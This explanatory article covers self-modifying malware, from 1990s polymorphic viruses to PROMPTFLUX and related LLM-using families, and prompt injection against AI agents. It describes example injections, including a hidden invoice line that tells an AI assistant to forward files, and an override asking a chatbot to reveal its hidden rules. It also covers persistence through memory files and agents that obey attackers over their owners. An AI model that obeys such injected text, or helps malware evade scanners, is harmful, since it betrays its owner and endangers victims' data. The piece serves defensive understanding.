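# Self-modifying malware and attacks that turn AI systems against their owners

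## How malware changes its form, and how text can take control of an AI agent

Malware is software written to act against the interests of the person whose machine it runs on. It includes viruses, which attach copies of themselves to other programs, and worms, which copy themselves to new machines on their own. The payload is the part that does the harm, such as by deleting files or stealing passwords. The rest of the program delivers, spreads or hides the payload.

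Some malware uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write or rewrite its code. Other attacks turn AI agents against their owners, the people or organisations they run for. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can run commands, change files or send messages. The two kinds of attack rest on different mechanisms, though headlines tend to merge them. Malware that disguises itself dates back to the 1980s, while the technique for subverting agents was only named in 2022.

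### Signatures, and malware built to evade them

The oldest way to find malware is to look for a signature, a fixed sequence of bytes found in a known specimen. A scanner reads the files on a disk and raises an alarm wherever the sequence appears. According to *Evolution of Computer Virus Concealment and Anti-Virus Techniques*, a 2011 survey, a signature must match one particular virus but not other viruses or normal programs, which makes this method hard.

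Signature scanning works very well against a simple virus, which copies itself exactly each time, so one signature catches every copy. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, written by the engineer Carey Nachenberg in 1996, describes what followed as a series of moves and countermoves.

Virus authors first turned to encryption. An encrypted virus consists of a scrambled body and a short decryption routine. When someone opens an infected program, the routine runs first, unscrambles the body and passes control to it. The virus uses a new key for each file it infects, so the scrambled body looks different each time and a signature taken from one copy won't match the next. Cascade, a virus for the DOS operating system, was an early example. But the decryption routine can't be scrambled, because the processor has to run it, and in these viruses it stayed the same from copy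 to copy. Antivirus companies therefore took their signatures from the routine instead.

Polymorphic malware closes that gap by also varying the decryption routine. In the design Nachenberg described, the virus carries a third part, a mutation engine. Once the virus is running, the engine randomly generates a new decryption routine that does the same job as the last but shares little or none of its code. The virus then encrypts a copy of the engine and of its own body, which is the same in every generation, and attaches both to a new program along with the new routine.

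The standard early example is a virus known as 1260, after the number of bytes it added to each file. *Evolution and Detection of Polymorphic and Metamorphic Malwares*, a survey from 2014, calls it the first known polymorphic malware and names Mark Washburn as its author. It took its infection method from an existing virus, Vienna, whose code had appeared in a book, but its disguise was new. Fridrik Skulason, who analysed the virus for the trade journal Virus Bulletin (1990), found that it scattered a random number of do-nothing instructions among the working instructions of its decryption routine, and sometimes reordered the working ones where order made no difference. The longest sequence common to all infected files was three bytes, which is too short for a signature. Three bytes can take about 16.8 million values, so any given three-byte sequence will turn up by chance about once in every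 17 megabytes of random data.

Skulason thought scanners could still detect 1260 by checking for two constant features. Every infected file began with a jump to a point exactly 1,260 bytes before its end, and the working instructions of the decryption routine always lay somewhere in the first 39 bytes of the viral code, although their order varied.

The technique spread, though less than its reputation suggests. Symantec dates the first widespread polymorphic infections to 1991. A year later, a virus writer known as Dark Avenger gave other authors a mutation engine with instructions. But by mid-1996, researchers counted only 20 polymorphic viruses in circulation, among more than 8,000 known viruses.

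Polymorphic malware must decrypt its body before the body can run, and the decrypted body is always the same, however much the decryption routine varies. A scanner can therefore run a suspect file inside a simulated computer, wait for the decrypted body to appear in memory, and then apply an ordinary signature to it.

### Code that rewrites itself

Metamorphic malware rewrites its own code in each generation but keeps doing the same thing, so its body isn't constant and it doesn't need a decryption routine. A harmless program that adds up a list of whole numbers can illustrate how this is possible.

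One version sets a running total to zero and walks along the list from left to right, adding each number as it comes. Given 3, 5, 8 and 4, its total goes 3, 8, 16, 20. Another version cuts the list in half, cuts the halves in half until only single numbers remain, and then adds the pieces back together: 3 and 5 make 8, 8 and 4 make 12, and 8 and 12 make 20. The two programs may not have a single line in common. A signature taken from the first will miss the second. But they return the same answer for every list of whole numbers anyone could give them, and a person who saw only what went in and what came out could not tell which was running. (Polymorphic malware, in these terms, is the first version every time, locked in a different box.)

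Smaller changes help too. A programmer can rename the running total, or insert a step that adds zero, without changing the sum. Early metamorphic viruses worked at about this level. *Hunting For Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) describes Win95/Regswap, which a virus writer called Vecna released in December 1998. Each generation kept the same instructions but used different registers, the small storage slots inside a processor. This is roughly the equivalent of renaming the running total. Regswap was an early metamorphic virus for Windows, but a few had already appeared on DOS. A signature with gaps where the register names would go could still detect Regswap.

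Win32/Ghost, which followed in 2000, shuffled the order of its ten subroutines, giving it 3,628,800 possible forms. Ordinary search patterns could detect Ghost too, because each subroutine stayed intact. How well a virus evades such patterns depends less on its number of variants than on the length of the longest distinctive piece of code they all share. Viruses of the Win95/Zperm family shared almost no distinctive code, because they inserted and removed jumps and junk instructions throughout, and sometimes replaced an instruction with an equivalent one. Ször and Ferrie concluded that no search pattern would find Zperm, in files or in memory, and that detecting it required a purpose-built program.

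Metamorphism works much better for some viruses than for others. Augusto (2026), in *Metamorphism*, calls metamorphic viruses virtually undetectable by the antivirus products on the market, which is hard to reconcile with Regswap and Ghost. A proof shows that no detector can be perfect against all possible viruses, but many actual viruses are still easy to catch.

The main obstacle for virus writers was labour. Even a polymorphic virus could take weeks or months to write, and bugs often kept it from spreading. Win32/Apparition reduced this work by carrying its own source code, the human-readable text from which a program is built. Whenever it found a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, on the infected machine, it added or removed junk in the source and rebuilt itself. Ször and Ferrie pointed out that code is much simpler to change in that form than after compilation.

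Language models make the short cut far more useful. They routinely rewrite source code so that it looks different but does the same job, so malware writers no longer have to build a mutation engine. PROMPTFLUX, a malware family documented by Google's threat analysts, prompts a model for such rewrites. In the older terminology, the results are closer to metamorphic than to polymorphic malware. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this but uses "polymorphism" for all the variants a model can produce.

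### From an owner's request to a tool call

An AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software, called a harness, that gathers the model's input and acts on its output. On its own, a language model can only continue a passage of text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it cannot open a file without the harness.

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to add up the invoices in a folder and email back the total. That request is only a fraction of the text the model receives. According to InfoQ (2026), the opening prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contains general instructions and a list of available tools, followed by the input. The tools include MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The input contains the user's message, details of the local environment and the contents of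 a settings file. The user never sees the finished prompt. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the user supplies pieces of it and the company's server decides how to arrange them.

The model's first output might be a short piece of structured text that names a tool for listing files and specifies the folder. Engineers call this a tool call. It is only text until the harness reads it, perhaps asks the owner for approval, and runs the tool. The harness then adds the list of files to the context, the text it keeps for the task, and sends the context back to the model. The model's next output is a call to read an invoice. After several rounds, the context contains all the invoices, and the model outputs a call to the email tool that includes the total.

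Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, write the loop as two equations, which in slightly simplified form are:

Tᵢ = M(Cᵢ)

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ exec(Tᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the context at round i, M is the model, and Tᵢ is the set of tool calls that the model produces from that context. The second line means that the next context is the old one plus the results of those calls, which the harness executes. This creates a security problem because anything a tool returns, including an invoice that somebody else wrote, becomes part of the context the model uses to produce its next action.

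### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software has a way to handle untrusted text. A database takes commands in a language called SQL, and in the early years of the web an attacker could type a fragment of SQL into a form and have the database run it. Programmers call this SQL injection. They fixed it by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database can never interpret the entry as a command.

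No such cure exists for language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). Inside the model there is no distinction between instructions and data, because "there is only ever 'next token'". The owner's request and the small print on an invoice reach the model in one stream of text, and either can influence what comes next. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions.

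In a direct injection the attacker types the text into the chat. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot to set aside its earlier instructions and reveal its hidden rules. (This can overlap with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Injection is about whose instructions the model follows, and the instructions themselves may be quite ordinary.)

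In an indirect injection, the attacker puts text in a web page, an email or a document and waits for somebody's AI system to process it, so the attacker needs no access to the chat. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. In the invoice case, a supplier could add a line in white type asking any AI assistant that reads the page to forward the whole folder to an outside address. The owner would see a normal invoice, but the model would also receive the hidden line, and the agent could carry out the instruction with its email tool.

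An AI agent that follows an attacker's text is a "confused deputy", an older security term for a program that uses its privileges to act for someone who lacks them. The agent can read files of the owner's that the attacker cannot. David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be repaired, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" and the risk can only be reduced.

Developers try to reduce this risk mainly by labeling each part of the context with a role and training the model to give some roles priority. OpenAI uses five roles, which are, from highest to lowest priority, system, developer, user, assistant and tool (the label for anything a tool returns). A model trained this way should give little weight to an instruction inside an invoice, and often it does. But the model only learns this ranking in training, and no mechanism enforces it.

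Filtering out known attack phrases is even weaker, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Signatures have the same problem with metamorphic code, except that rewording an instruction doesn't require a rewriting engine.

### Files that an agent reads at every start

An injected line in an invoice lasts only until the session ends, when the context that held it disappears. But agents also have memory and settings files, text files that they load at the start of every session and treat as standing instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, two widely used coding agents, each have one. The owner of the small firm might use such a file to record that totals should be in euros, or that no invoice may leave the company, instead of repeating it every morning.

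Some of these files apply to a single project. Others apply to the user's whole account, and the agent loads them whatever it is working on. The files are usually plain text, so they are easy to edit for both the owner and the many agents that can write to files. An attacker who can get the model to read one line of text may therefore be able to make the agent copy that line into its own standing instructions.

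Li and colleagues examined the harnesses of 12 agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and found two ways in which text from a low-trust source could gain more influence over the agent. The text could move into a more trusted role, for instance from a tool's output into a file that the harness loads under that role. It could also move to a place where it lasts longer or applies more widely, such as a memory file that the agent loads in every later project. Their threat model assumes that the attacker has no access to the victim's machine and controls only some outside content or a third-party add-on. Attacks of this kind succeeded against all 12 agents, and the team counted 282 vulnerable sources of context. These demonstrations by researchers show that such attacks are possible, but don't measure how often criminals use them. Some vendors, including those of Codex and Gemini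 CLI, have since released versions meant to reduce the problem.

### Three degrees of losing control

"The attacker took over the agent" can describe quite different situations, so it helps to separate three degrees of control. Here, words like "obey" describe only whose instructions the agent's actions fit, not what the agent wants.

At the first degree, the agent obeys its owner but also does something hidden. It adds up the invoices and emails the right total, but in between it sends a copy of the folder to a stranger. The owner sees a correct answer and has no reason to look further, so the theft may go unnoticed longer than an obvious failure would.

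In the second degree, the two sets of instructions conflict and the agent follows the attacker's. For example, the owner has said that no invoice may leave the company, but the injected text says to send the invoices out, and the agent sends them. The ranking of roles should protect the owner here. Text that the agent treats as coming from a more trusted role is so valuable to an attacker because the training that should favour the owner's instructions may then favour the attacker's.

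At the third degree, the owner's corrections do not last. The owner notices the outgoing emails and tells the agent to stop, and it does. The next morning, the agent starts a new session without that correction in its context, loads its memory file with the attacker's line still in it, and starts sending the emails again. An owner who doesn't know about the file could repeat the correction every day without removing the cause. Deleting the line would remove it, provided the attacker has left no other copy.

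The third degree is control that persists over time, and it can occur with either of the other two. A hidden side task that the agent runs every morning may be worse for the owner than the agent openly disobeying once.

### The model as tool and the model as victim

In malware such as PROMPTFLUX, the model is the attacker's tool. The attacker chooses the model and writes the request, and the model carries it out, possibly after a jailbreak. The harm falls on the owner of the infected machine, who may never have used an AI system. In prompt injection, the agent belongs to the victim and can reach the victim's files and passwords. The attacker supplies only text, which subverts the model, and the agent's owner suffers the loss.

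When an attacker uses a model as a tool, the company that runs the model can close the attacker's account, and antivirus software can look for the malware on the infected machine. Those measures do little for an agent that has read an invoice containing an attacker's instructions, but limiting what the agent can do after it reads text from strangers helps.

A single attack can involve both techniques. Malware might use a model to rewrite its own code, then plant instructions in the settings file of an AI agent it finds on the victim's machine. It might also attack the victim's agent and use it in place of the outside model, asking it to search the disk for anything valuable.

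## PROMPTFLUX, a script that asks a language model to rewrite it

PROMPTFLUX is a Windows script designed to evade antivirus scanners by having Gemini, Google's language model, rewrite the script's source code. Google Threat Intelligence Group found it in early June 2025 and described it that November in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), without linking it to any known group. The samples were unfinished, and the design works only if several things go right at every rewrite.

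### The design

PROMPTFLUX is a dropper, a program that installs other software on a machine. It is written in VBScript, a Microsoft scripting language that Windows runs directly from source text. This suits a program meant to rewrite itself because, unlike Win32/Apparition, it needs no compiler and only has to save a new text file.

When a person opens the script, it unpacks and runs an ordinary installer as a decoy. The file names were lures. One suggested a screen recorder, which could appeal to almost anyone. Google's analysts associated such broad lures with criminals who are after money.

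Behind the decoy, a module named "Thinking Robot" contacts Gemini at intervals. It connects through the model's API, the interface that lets other programs use it, and identifies itself with a key written into the script. It sends a fixed request for VBScript code that will help it evade antivirus software, and tells the model to return only code. No person reads the reply before Windows tries to run it, so a sentence of explanation above the code would stop the script with an error.

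In the full design, the script saves the disguised new version in the Windows Startup folder, so it runs whenever the user logs in. It also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. The script requests the latest stable release of its chosen Gemini model rather than a numbered version, so it should keep working when Google retires an old one.

In one of several variants Google found, a function named "Thinging" replaced the Thinking Robot and prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite the entire source code. The prompt instructed the model to act as an expert in disguising VBScript and to keep the decoy, the key and the instructions for the next rewrite in each new version. Because it contained the rewrite instructions, each version could produce the next one.

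Google's analysts described the malware author's goal as a metamorphic script. A scanner might still detect such a script by searching for the decoy or the key, which every version has to contain, unless the model also found a new way to encode them each time.

### What the samples did not do

In the samples with the Thinking Robot, the author had "commented out" the function that would have replaced the script with a new version, which means marking the lines so that the computer skips them. The code that saved Gemini's replies to a log file was still active. These samples could request new code and record the replies, but they could not install any of it.

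The script also contained a mechanism to limit its Gemini requests. Someone testing an idea might well want a log and a limit, and Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing. Google did not report whether the hourly variant ever completed a rewrite.

The analysts also saw no evidence that PROMPTFLUX could compromise a victim's device or network. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the activity and used what it learned to train Gemini to refuse such requests.

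Of the five malware families Google listed, it described only PROMPTFLUX as rewriting its own source code. Some of the coverage gave a different impression. On the day Google published its findings, SiliconANGLE ran the headline *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025). Geller (2025), in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*, reported that at least five malware families were using AI to reinvent themselves.

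Google had seen three of the five in real operations, and none of those three rewrote itself. PROMPTSTEAL requests commands from a model, QUIETVAULT uses AI tools already on the victim's machine to search for secrets, and FRUITSHELL contains text meant to mislead AI-based security software. Google classed PROMPTFLUX, which was designed to rewrite itself, and the ransomware PROMPTLOCK as experimental.

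Google's own summary made the confusion likely. In it, Google named PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL together as tools that disguise their own code, and announced that attackers were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations. Sandra Joyce, the vice-president who runs the threat intelligence group, was more careful in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, where she wrote that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware.

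### What each rewrite depends on

The mutation engines of the 1990s were part of the virus and needed nothing from outside it. PROMPTFLUX instead uses a model on Google's computers, so each rewrite requires a network connection, a valid API key, a model that does not refuse the request, and output that still works.

The script cannot rewrite itself without a connection, or on a network that blocks traffic to Gemini, as a company might do if its staff don't need it. The malware can still run, but a signature taken from its current version will keep matching.

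The key is a more serious weakness, because every copy of a given version contains it. An analyst who obtains one sample can read the key, and Google can then disable it, which stops every copy that uses it from rewriting itself. Attackers can prepare for this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor whose operators can replace its Gemini keys remotely.

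An attacker could avoid both problems by including an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, in the malware. But a model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would make the malware hard to disguise as a screen recorder. Smaller models take up less space but are more likely to get the code wrong.

The model also has to comply with a request that openly mentions evading antivirus software. Using the latest release could make a refusal more likely, since a newer model may have stronger safeguards. If the script installed whatever came back, a refusal would do it more damage than no reply, because the text of the refusal would replace its code.

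Finally, the new version has to run, and in the hourly variant it must also be able to obtain the next rewrite. If the model gets one character of the key wrong or leaves out the instructions for the next version, the script might still run its decoy and copy itself to other drives, but it could never obtain another rewrite. A more basic mistake, such as an unclosed quotation mark, could stop the script from running altogether.

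### The odds of lasting a day

Even a small rate of such mistakes adds up quickly at one rewrite an hour. Suppose that the connection, the key and the model's compliance never fail. Each new version works with probability p, independently of the others, and replaces the old one without a test or a backup. "Works" here includes being able to produce the next version. The line is unbranched, meaning that each version has one successor. The probability that it survives n rewrites is then

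P(n) = pⁿ

With p = 0.95, the chance of surviving 24 rewrites is 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. With p = 0.99 it is about 0.79.

| Chance that one rewrite works | Chance of lasting a day (24 rewrites) | Chance of lasting a week (168 rewrites) | Rewrites before the chance falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.0002 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 693 |

These probabilities are only illustrations, because Google published no success rate for PROMPTFLUX. The true rate might also change between generations, because each rewrite starts from the last one, and the code could become more tangled and harder to rewrite correctly.

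Testing would improve the odds a great deal. Imagine that the script tries out each new version before adopting it, and requests another whenever the test fails. If the test passes every working version and catches nine out of ten broken ones, the share of adopted versions that work rises from 0.95 to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.9948

and the chance of lasting a day rises from 0.29 to about 0.88. But the author would have to write a test that checks the key and the instructions for the next rewrite as well as the decoy. Each trial run would also give security software more activity to notice. Keeping the previous version as a backup would be simpler, though it would leave an older copy on the disk for a scanner to find.

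Running many copies in parallel would also make it more likely that at least one survives. If ten infected machines each run their own line with p = 0.95, the chance that at least one line lasts the day is about 0.97. With a hundred machines, about 29 lines would survive on average. That may be enough for an attacker who wants the malware to persist somewhere, but it's little use to one who needs to stay on a particular machine.

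The lines could also branch, with every version producing two successors instead of one. An average of 1.9 would work, and the whole family would have only about a 0.3% chance of dying out. But within a day it would grow to nearly five million working copies, all sending requests to Gemini, and Google would probably notice. More copies also wouldn't help if something made them all fail together, such as the loss of a key they share.

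### Malware that requests code but keeps its own form

Other malware from the same period queries a model for commands to run, without changing its own code. A faulty answer therefore does much less harm to the malware. A bad command may fail to copy a folder, but the malware remains intact and can query the model again.

PROMPTSTEAL is the best-documented case from a real operation. In June 2025 Google identified APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using it against Ukraine. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported the same malware as LAMEHUG. Google Threat Intelligence Group said this was the first time its analysts had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

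PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator and takes the user through prompts for making pictures. In the background it sends requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. The attackers probably used stolen access tokens. One request asks for Windows commands that collect information about the computer and its network, and another asks for commands that copy documents from the user's folders. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands it gets back without checking them and sends the results to the attackers' server.

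Requesting the commands from the model keeps them out of the file, so a scanner won't find them there. Their wording may also vary from one run to the next. But the program that requests them doesn't change, and it has to contain the requests. Google found newer samples with added disguise and a different way of communicating with the attackers. It described those changes as continued development of the malware and did not attribute them to the model.

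PROMPTLOCK applies a similar idea to ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. While running, it has a model write short scripts in the Lua language that can search the disk, copy data out and encrypt files on Windows and Linux. Google classed it as a proof of concept, so it shows that someone could build such malware but is not evidence of an attack.

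HONESTCUE, which Google first observed in September 2025, comes closer to PROMPTFLUX because it also requests source code from Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) explains that HONESTCUE requests a second program, written in C#, that downloads and runs another piece of malware, rather than using the model to update itself. HONESTCUE compiles this program with a legitimate Windows component and runs it directly in memory, so no file containing it reaches the disk.

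HONESTCUE's requests are also harder for a model to recognise as malicious than PROMPTFLUX's. PROMPTFLUX openly asks for help against antivirus software, while HONESTCUE asks for a short program that downloads and runs a file, as many ordinary installers do. Google's analysts thought this request was unlikely to look malicious without any sign of the surrounding malware. Safeguards that depend on a request's wording would therefore be less effective against HONESTCUE.

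HONESTCUE, too, looked like a work in progress. One of its requests was only for a program that displays a greeting. The samples showed small, incremental changes, and a single account had submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, perhaps to see which would detect them. Google suspected that one person or a small group was behind HONESTCUE, probably at the proof-of-concept stage.

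Google's May 2026 report confuses HONESTCUE with PROMPTFLUX. It describes HONESTCUE as malware that requests VBScript in order to modify itself, which matches Google's earlier description of PROMPTFLUX almost word for word and contradicts the more reliable, detailed analysis from February.

### Self-rewriting in live operations

As of May 2026, Google had reported no case of malware using a language model to rewrite itself in a live operation. In its report that month, Google still described PROMPTFLUX as experimental. It also said that AI-driven coding had sped up the development of polymorphic malware, but the new examples it gave from real intrusions did not use a language model to rewrite themselves.

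Those examples were CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which hackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain code, apparently written by a language model, that does nothing except make the malware look harmless. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 separate places. In CANFAIL, comments identify unused blocks of code, which suggests that the attackers asked a model for filler and left its comments in. The filler is a modern form of the junk instructions in older viruses. The attackers added it before they sent the malware out, so they could test the result first, and it needs no connection or key on the victim's machine.

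Google's view is limited because it can see requests to Gemini much more easily than requests to a competitor's model or to one on an attacker's own computer. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) offers a second view, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It covers 405 samples that involved AI in some way. Only 12 had turned up on computers running Cortex XDR, the company's security software for individual machines. The rest, about 97%, existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, the isolated environments where analysts run suspicious files.

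McBroom concluded that the AI component "does not evade detection", because it changes how people write malware, not how the malware runs. But her sample included programs that only borrowed the name of an AI product, so the 12 are not a count of self-rewriting malware. Palo Alto Networks also sells the products in question, and its figures would omit any malware they failed to detect.

Later in 2026, Google reported that attackers were using AI agents more. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes one system in the November report. It studied software updates, worked out which weaknesses they fixed and attacked computers that had not yet installed them. Google's researchers found the system on a server. An attack program that runs there has less need to rewrite itself because the victim's antivirus software never scans it. According to NTN24's *Google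 lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, such tools still favoured speed over stealth and left recognisable traces, although Google expected them to become stealthier as models improved.

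## An experiment on how much disguise a language model provides

PROMPTFLUX was unfinished, so it cannot show how well a language model would disguise malware if the rewriting worked. Hortea and colleagues tested this in their May 2026 study, *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*. They had Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, write the same data-theft program 200 times and measured how much the versions differed. The code varied a great deal, but one fixed signature caught every complete program. The signature worked largely because of how the experiment was designed, which affects how much the result should reassure defenders.

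### Two hundred programs with the same job

The program had four parts, all written in Lua, the scripting language that PROMPTLOCK also used. One part searched a folder for files of a certain type, one encrypted them, one sent them to a server, and the last ran the other three in order. Hortea and colleagues chose Lua partly because it has so few ready-made functions that the model had to write most things itself, including the cipher. This allows more variety than a language like Python, where many versions might call the same library, so the results may overstate how much a model's code would vary in other languages.

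For 100 of the programs, the researchers described only what each part had to do. For the other 100, they also told the model to write code that differed from earlier versions, gave it a summary of the choices it had already made, and named some features it could vary, such as how the program searched folders.

The team counted only working code. For the first three parts, a second instance of Claude wrote tests, and an ordinary control program sent any failure back to the first instance for correction. The control program then checked the finished program by running it on dummy files, decrypting whatever reached a simulated server on the same machine, and comparing the result with the originals byte by byte. Without this check, the team could have mistaken errors for variety, because two broken programs can differ in many ways.

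### Measuring structure and meaning

The researchers used two measures of difference. Tree edit distance compares the structure of two programs. A harmless example is a pair of formulas that each double a number and add one:

(x + x) + 1

(2 × x) + 1

A computer reads each formula as a small tree with five nodes. The final addition is at the top, with the 1 on one branch and the doubling on the other. Two changes turn the first tree into the second: the inner plus sign becomes a multiplication sign, and one x becomes a 2. In general, a change can add, remove or relabel a node, and

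structural distance = fewest changes needed / nodes in the larger tree

The distance here is 2/5, or 0.4, although the formulas give the same answer for every number. Identical trees have a distance of 0.

Embedding distance is meant to capture differences in meaning. A separate model trained on code, UniXcoder, converts each program into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and programs with similar purposes tend to get similar lists. If θ is the angle between two lists, pictured as arrows, then

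embedding distance = 1 − cos θ

Suppose the two formulas had the very short embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3). The cosine of the angle between them would be 24/25, or 0.96, so the distance would be 0.04. The formulas would be far apart in structure but close in meaning, which is roughly what an attacker wants from a disguise.

"Meaning" is a loose word here, because UniXcoder works from the programs' text and never runs them. It may place two programs close together because they use the same function names.

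### How the four parts varied

The table gives the average distance between pairs of versions, with and without the request for variety. The last column gives the share of versions produced with that request that a clustering program could not place in any group by structure.

| Part | Structure, no request | Structure, variety requested | Embedding, no request | Embedding, variety requested | Not grouped, variety requested |
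|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 93% |
| Encrypting | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 88% |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 2% |
| Running the other parts | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 90% |

Claude varied the code a good deal without being asked. To search folders, 60 versions used a routine that calls itself for each subfolder, while 40 worked through a list of folders still to visit. The ciphers varied too, but 89 of them shared a broad design called a Feistel network, which splits the data in half and repeatedly uses one half to scramble the other. When asked for variety, Claude mentioned that structure in only 31 versions, and the researchers reported that no two ciphers had the same design.

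The request made the most difference to the script that ran the other parts. Without the request, versions of this script were nearly identical and 53 to 67 lines long. With it, they were 93 to 246 lines long, and some processed the stolen files in an order taken from obscure number sequences, such as the Padovan numbers. This ordering serves only as disguise, like the do-nothing instructions in the 1260 virus.

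Security companies receive far too many samples to study one at a time, so they use clustering software to sort similar ones into families. Hortea and colleagues used DBSCAN, a common method that groups programs with enough close neighbours and leaves out the rest. When they requested variety, DBSCAN left out at least 88% of the versions in three of the four parts.

The sending part showed the opposite pattern. DBSCAN left 81% of the versions ungrouped when the model was not asked for variety, but only 2% when it was. Nearly all the versions written with a request for variety fell into two families, depending on which network protocol they used, and 92 of the 100 encoded the data in the same way. Asking a model for variety may therefore lead it to choose the same alternative repeatedly.

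The 88% figure also depends on how close programs must be to count as neighbours. For each set of programs, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the most clearly separated groups. When variety was requested, it was 0.125 for the searching part and 0.35 for the sending part. A looser threshold would leave fewer programs ungrouped, though it might also pull in unrelated software. The versions didn't form tight families, but a defender who accepted looser ones might still have linked them.

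When the team clustered by embedding instead, all the requested-variety versions of the searching part fell into one group, and the same happened with the encrypting and sending parts. This grouping would help a defender recognise a malware family, unless ordinary scripts also fell into the same groups, and the study included no ordinary scripts to compare. Hortea and colleagues oddly treat the result as a gain for the attacker, because the embedding model could not tell the variants apart.

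### What a working version cost

A working program cost $0.41 on average without the request for variety and $0.73 with it. These figures assume a discount for text that the prompts repeat. At full price they would be $0.44 and $1.16.

The study's cost table covers the calls in which Claude wrote the program, but not the 670 calls in which it wrote tests. But the totals imply prices of $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, so a cheaper model that wrote equally good code would reduce the cost in proportion. Even if testing doubled the cost, an attacker could give each of 1,000 victims a different program for less than $1,500.

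Asking for variety used about five times as many tokens, mainly because the summaries of earlier versions made the prompts longer. It required few extra attempts. A run without corrections took seven calls, and runs averaged 7.5 calls without the request for variety and 7.9 with it. The encrypting part caused the most trouble, since a new cipher is useless unless it can be reversed.

When the model was asked for variety, 37 of the 100 programs needed at least one extra call to it. A failed attempt costs well under a dollar for an attacker who prepares programs in advance, but one bad rewrite could end a line of PROMPTFLUX copies.

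### The joints that never changed

To test whether signatures still worked, the researchers broke each program into its smallest units, such as names and brackets, and looked for sequences of one to ten units that many versions shared. They ignored sequences made entirely of Lua's vocabulary because these would also appear in harmless scripts.

In the sending part, they found sequences of every length they tested that appeared in all 100 versions, whether or not they had requested variety. The same was true of the part that ran the others. Every complete program contained both parts, so a single signature could catch every program. The searching and encrypting parts were only slightly harder to detect. Even with sequences of ten units, three signatures were enough to cover every version of either part.

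The signatures worked because the parts had to work together. The last part loaded the others by their file names, and it called the sending function by a fixed name, with the data, address and port number in a fixed order. Claude changed the code inside each part but kept these names and this order, a result Hortea and colleagues call "wide but shallow".

The list-adding programs show how this can happen. An accounting program that adds up invoices might call whatever function is named "add_up". A programmer could supply either list-adding program but would have to name it "add_up", so a search for that name would find either one.

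### Whether other malware would have the same joints

Hortea and colleagues' prompts fixed these joints by specifying which functions each part had to provide and, for the last part, listing the exact functions it could call. The researchers write that the model treats the joints as immutable, which makes it sound like a habit of Claude's, but a model that followed its instructions would have kept them. The experiment therefore can't show whether Claude would have left the joints alone if it had been free to change them.

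Such names only have to match within a program, so an attacker could change them from one program to the next without using a language model. Regswap did something similar with registers in 1998. As with Regswap, a signature that left gaps for the names might still work, but the researchers did not test one.

Hortea and colleagues accept that their result may not hold for a program written as a single block, which would have no joints of this kind. They expect such programs to be harder to detect, but they did not generate any, so how much harder is unknown.

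The signature test also favored defenders, because the researchers chose the best pattern after seeing all 100 versions. Someone with one captured copy would have to guess which lines would recur. An experienced analyst might well pick the file names of the parts, but the study did not measure how often such guesses succeed. The scanner must also be able to read the script. If the attacker encrypted it, as older polymorphic malware does, the recurring lines would be hidden with the rest of the script until it ran.

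In another respect, the test put defenders at a disadvantage by leaving out behavioural detection. However different their code looked, all 200 programs still searched for files, encrypted them and sent them away.

The parts of malware that connect to the outside world may be harder to change, because something else has to change with them. *Promptmorphism* (2026), a report from the security company Gen Digital, describes a loader that criminals rent out. A loader is a small program that unpacks or downloads the main malware. Within days, its makers hid the encrypted payload in several different places in the file, split it into about ten pieces, and changed the cipher in at least one version. But the loader still had to hand over control to the next stage. Gen Digital advises defenders to concentrate on that handover, and on the servers and data formats that stay the same while the loader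 changes.

The company also suggests that attackers who reuse prompts may accidentally create a new kind of fingerprint. Something very similar happened in the experiment, where fixed wording in the prompts produced fixed wording in the code. But the loader is weak evidence about language models, because Gen Digital does not establish that a model wrote it and says that a template or an automated build system could also produce such rapid changes. The company also gives no detection rates.

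### Rewritten malware against real scanners

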